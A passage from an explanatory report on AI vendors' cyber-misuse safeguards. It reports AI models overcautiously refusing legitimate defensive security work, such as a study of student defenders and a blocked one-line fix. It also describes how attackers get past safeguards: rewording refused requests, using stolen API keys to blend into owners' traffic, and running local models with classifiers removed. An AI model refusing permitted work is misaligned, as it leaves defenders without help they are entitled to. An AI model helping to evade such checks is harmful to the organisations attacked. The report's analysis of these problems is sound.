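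That improvement should prevent accidents in honest tests. But it protects outsiders from a dishonest customer only if someone other than the customer sets the limits. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked AI companies, wrote his own scope files.

### Testers who get refused

Defenders have to study attacks, so their requests often look like an attacker's. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) analysed 2,390 interactions between language models and students defending live systems in a US college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them outright. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none for log analysis.

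Requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. This was true even when users said they were on the defending team. Some of the difference may reflect the tasks themselves, since people use those words more often in riskier work. Still, refusing a request to harden a system is difficult to justify, whatever words it contains. The result also seems inconsistent with the criminal cases, where a similar claim seemed to help users avoid refusals. But the criminals kept adjusting their requests, while the students weren't trying to get past refusals.

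techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post by a product engineer, describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but a safeguard then blocked the one-line fix. techtipsy also objects to Anthropic's verification programme, which requires waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. A vendor must store sessions to look for patterns across them, but a company with confidential code has good reason to dislike the retention rule.

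*Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that filters on ChatGPT and Claude can block vulnerability researchers even when they have the owner's permission. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports complaints from other researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly available models with the guardrails removed.

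The developers mostly acknowledge the problem. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it expected the safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended. It told Fortune that it would widen access once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". Its main answer, like Anthropic's, is verification. Verification is reasonable for a security firm that tests systems every day, but less so for an ordinary programmer who comes across one flaw and wants to fix it that afternoon.

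When GPT-5.5 flags a request, OpenAI's warning suggests that the user rephrase it if the flag seems wrong. This is sensible advice for honest users, but attackers in several of the documented cases also reworded their requests. A safeguard that can be bypassed this way will probably delay honest users more than persistent criminals.

Wrongly refusing defenders also weakens security. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review of 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. Software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software, which the manufacturer fixed. OpenAI chose these examples, but they show what is lost if such users are refused.

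### Attackers behind somebody else's key

An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to an AI vendor. Whoever holds it can send requests as that customer. Anthropic says criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to get free computing power, and that using it also hides them because their activity appears to come from the key's owner.

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. They stole their victims' AI keys during several intrusions and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they broke into. One operator also used the stolen access to continue building a shop for stolen payment cards.

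In spring 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist rotated among several keys, which mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic.

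No single party could easily see the whole of such an operation:

| Observer | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | The requests, the results and the key in use | Who holds the key, and any work done with other models |
| Owner of the key | Unexpected usage or a larger bill | What the thief asked the model to do |
| Organisation under attack | Strange logins, commands and copied data | Which model was involved, and its instructions |

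Classifiers and probes can still flag requests made with a stolen key, because the key doesn't hide their content. However, account history becomes a less reliable signal. A new account that immediately asks for exploits stands out, but the same requests from an established software company may look like its security team at work. Banning the customer would also punish the victim of the theft. Revoking the key is fairer, but it does little if the attacker has several more.

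Verified access could make key theft more harmful, because a key stolen from a vetted security firm might unlock work that an ordinary key would not. Anthropic doesn't say that this happened in either case. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required people with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. This protects account sign-in, but not necessarily a key left in published code. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must come from approved networks by default, which addresses key theft more directly. An attacker who controls a machine inside the customer's network might still get through.

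Attackers can also buy access from unofficial resellers, who get stolen keys and logged-in sessions from criminal brokers and replace each one when it stops working. A ban then removes one source of supply, and the buyer may hardly notice. Some resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials.

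### Attack frameworks that work with other models

GTG-1002 had to build its own software for directing Claude. Anthropic says publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of that software, and that several operations in its 2026 report used these frameworks or versions of them. Since the model is only one component, an attacker may be able to replace it. GTG-50029's sub-agents were already checking findings from different AI models.

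If an attacker switches to another vendor's model, that vendor has to detect the activity from scratch unless a competitor has warned it. If the attacker runs a model on their own hardware, no vendor receives the requests or has an account to ban, and the attacker can remove any classifier that came with the software. Identity checks restrict only the models that require them, so how much they slow an attacker down depends on how much better those models are than the ones anyone can download.

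Vendors can also leave gaps in their own products. Anthropic described its real-time blocking as a feature of its most capable models, and techtipsy complains that Claude recommended an older model when it refused security work. The older model also resisted, but an attacker given the same suggestion can try that model too.

An organisation can detect an intrusion whichever model the attacker uses. According to Anthropic, none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, exposed services, unpatched equipment and phishing, all of which leave traces that security teams already know how to look for. But those teams have less time to respond when an intruder can go from a single token to control of a company's cloud systems in three hours.
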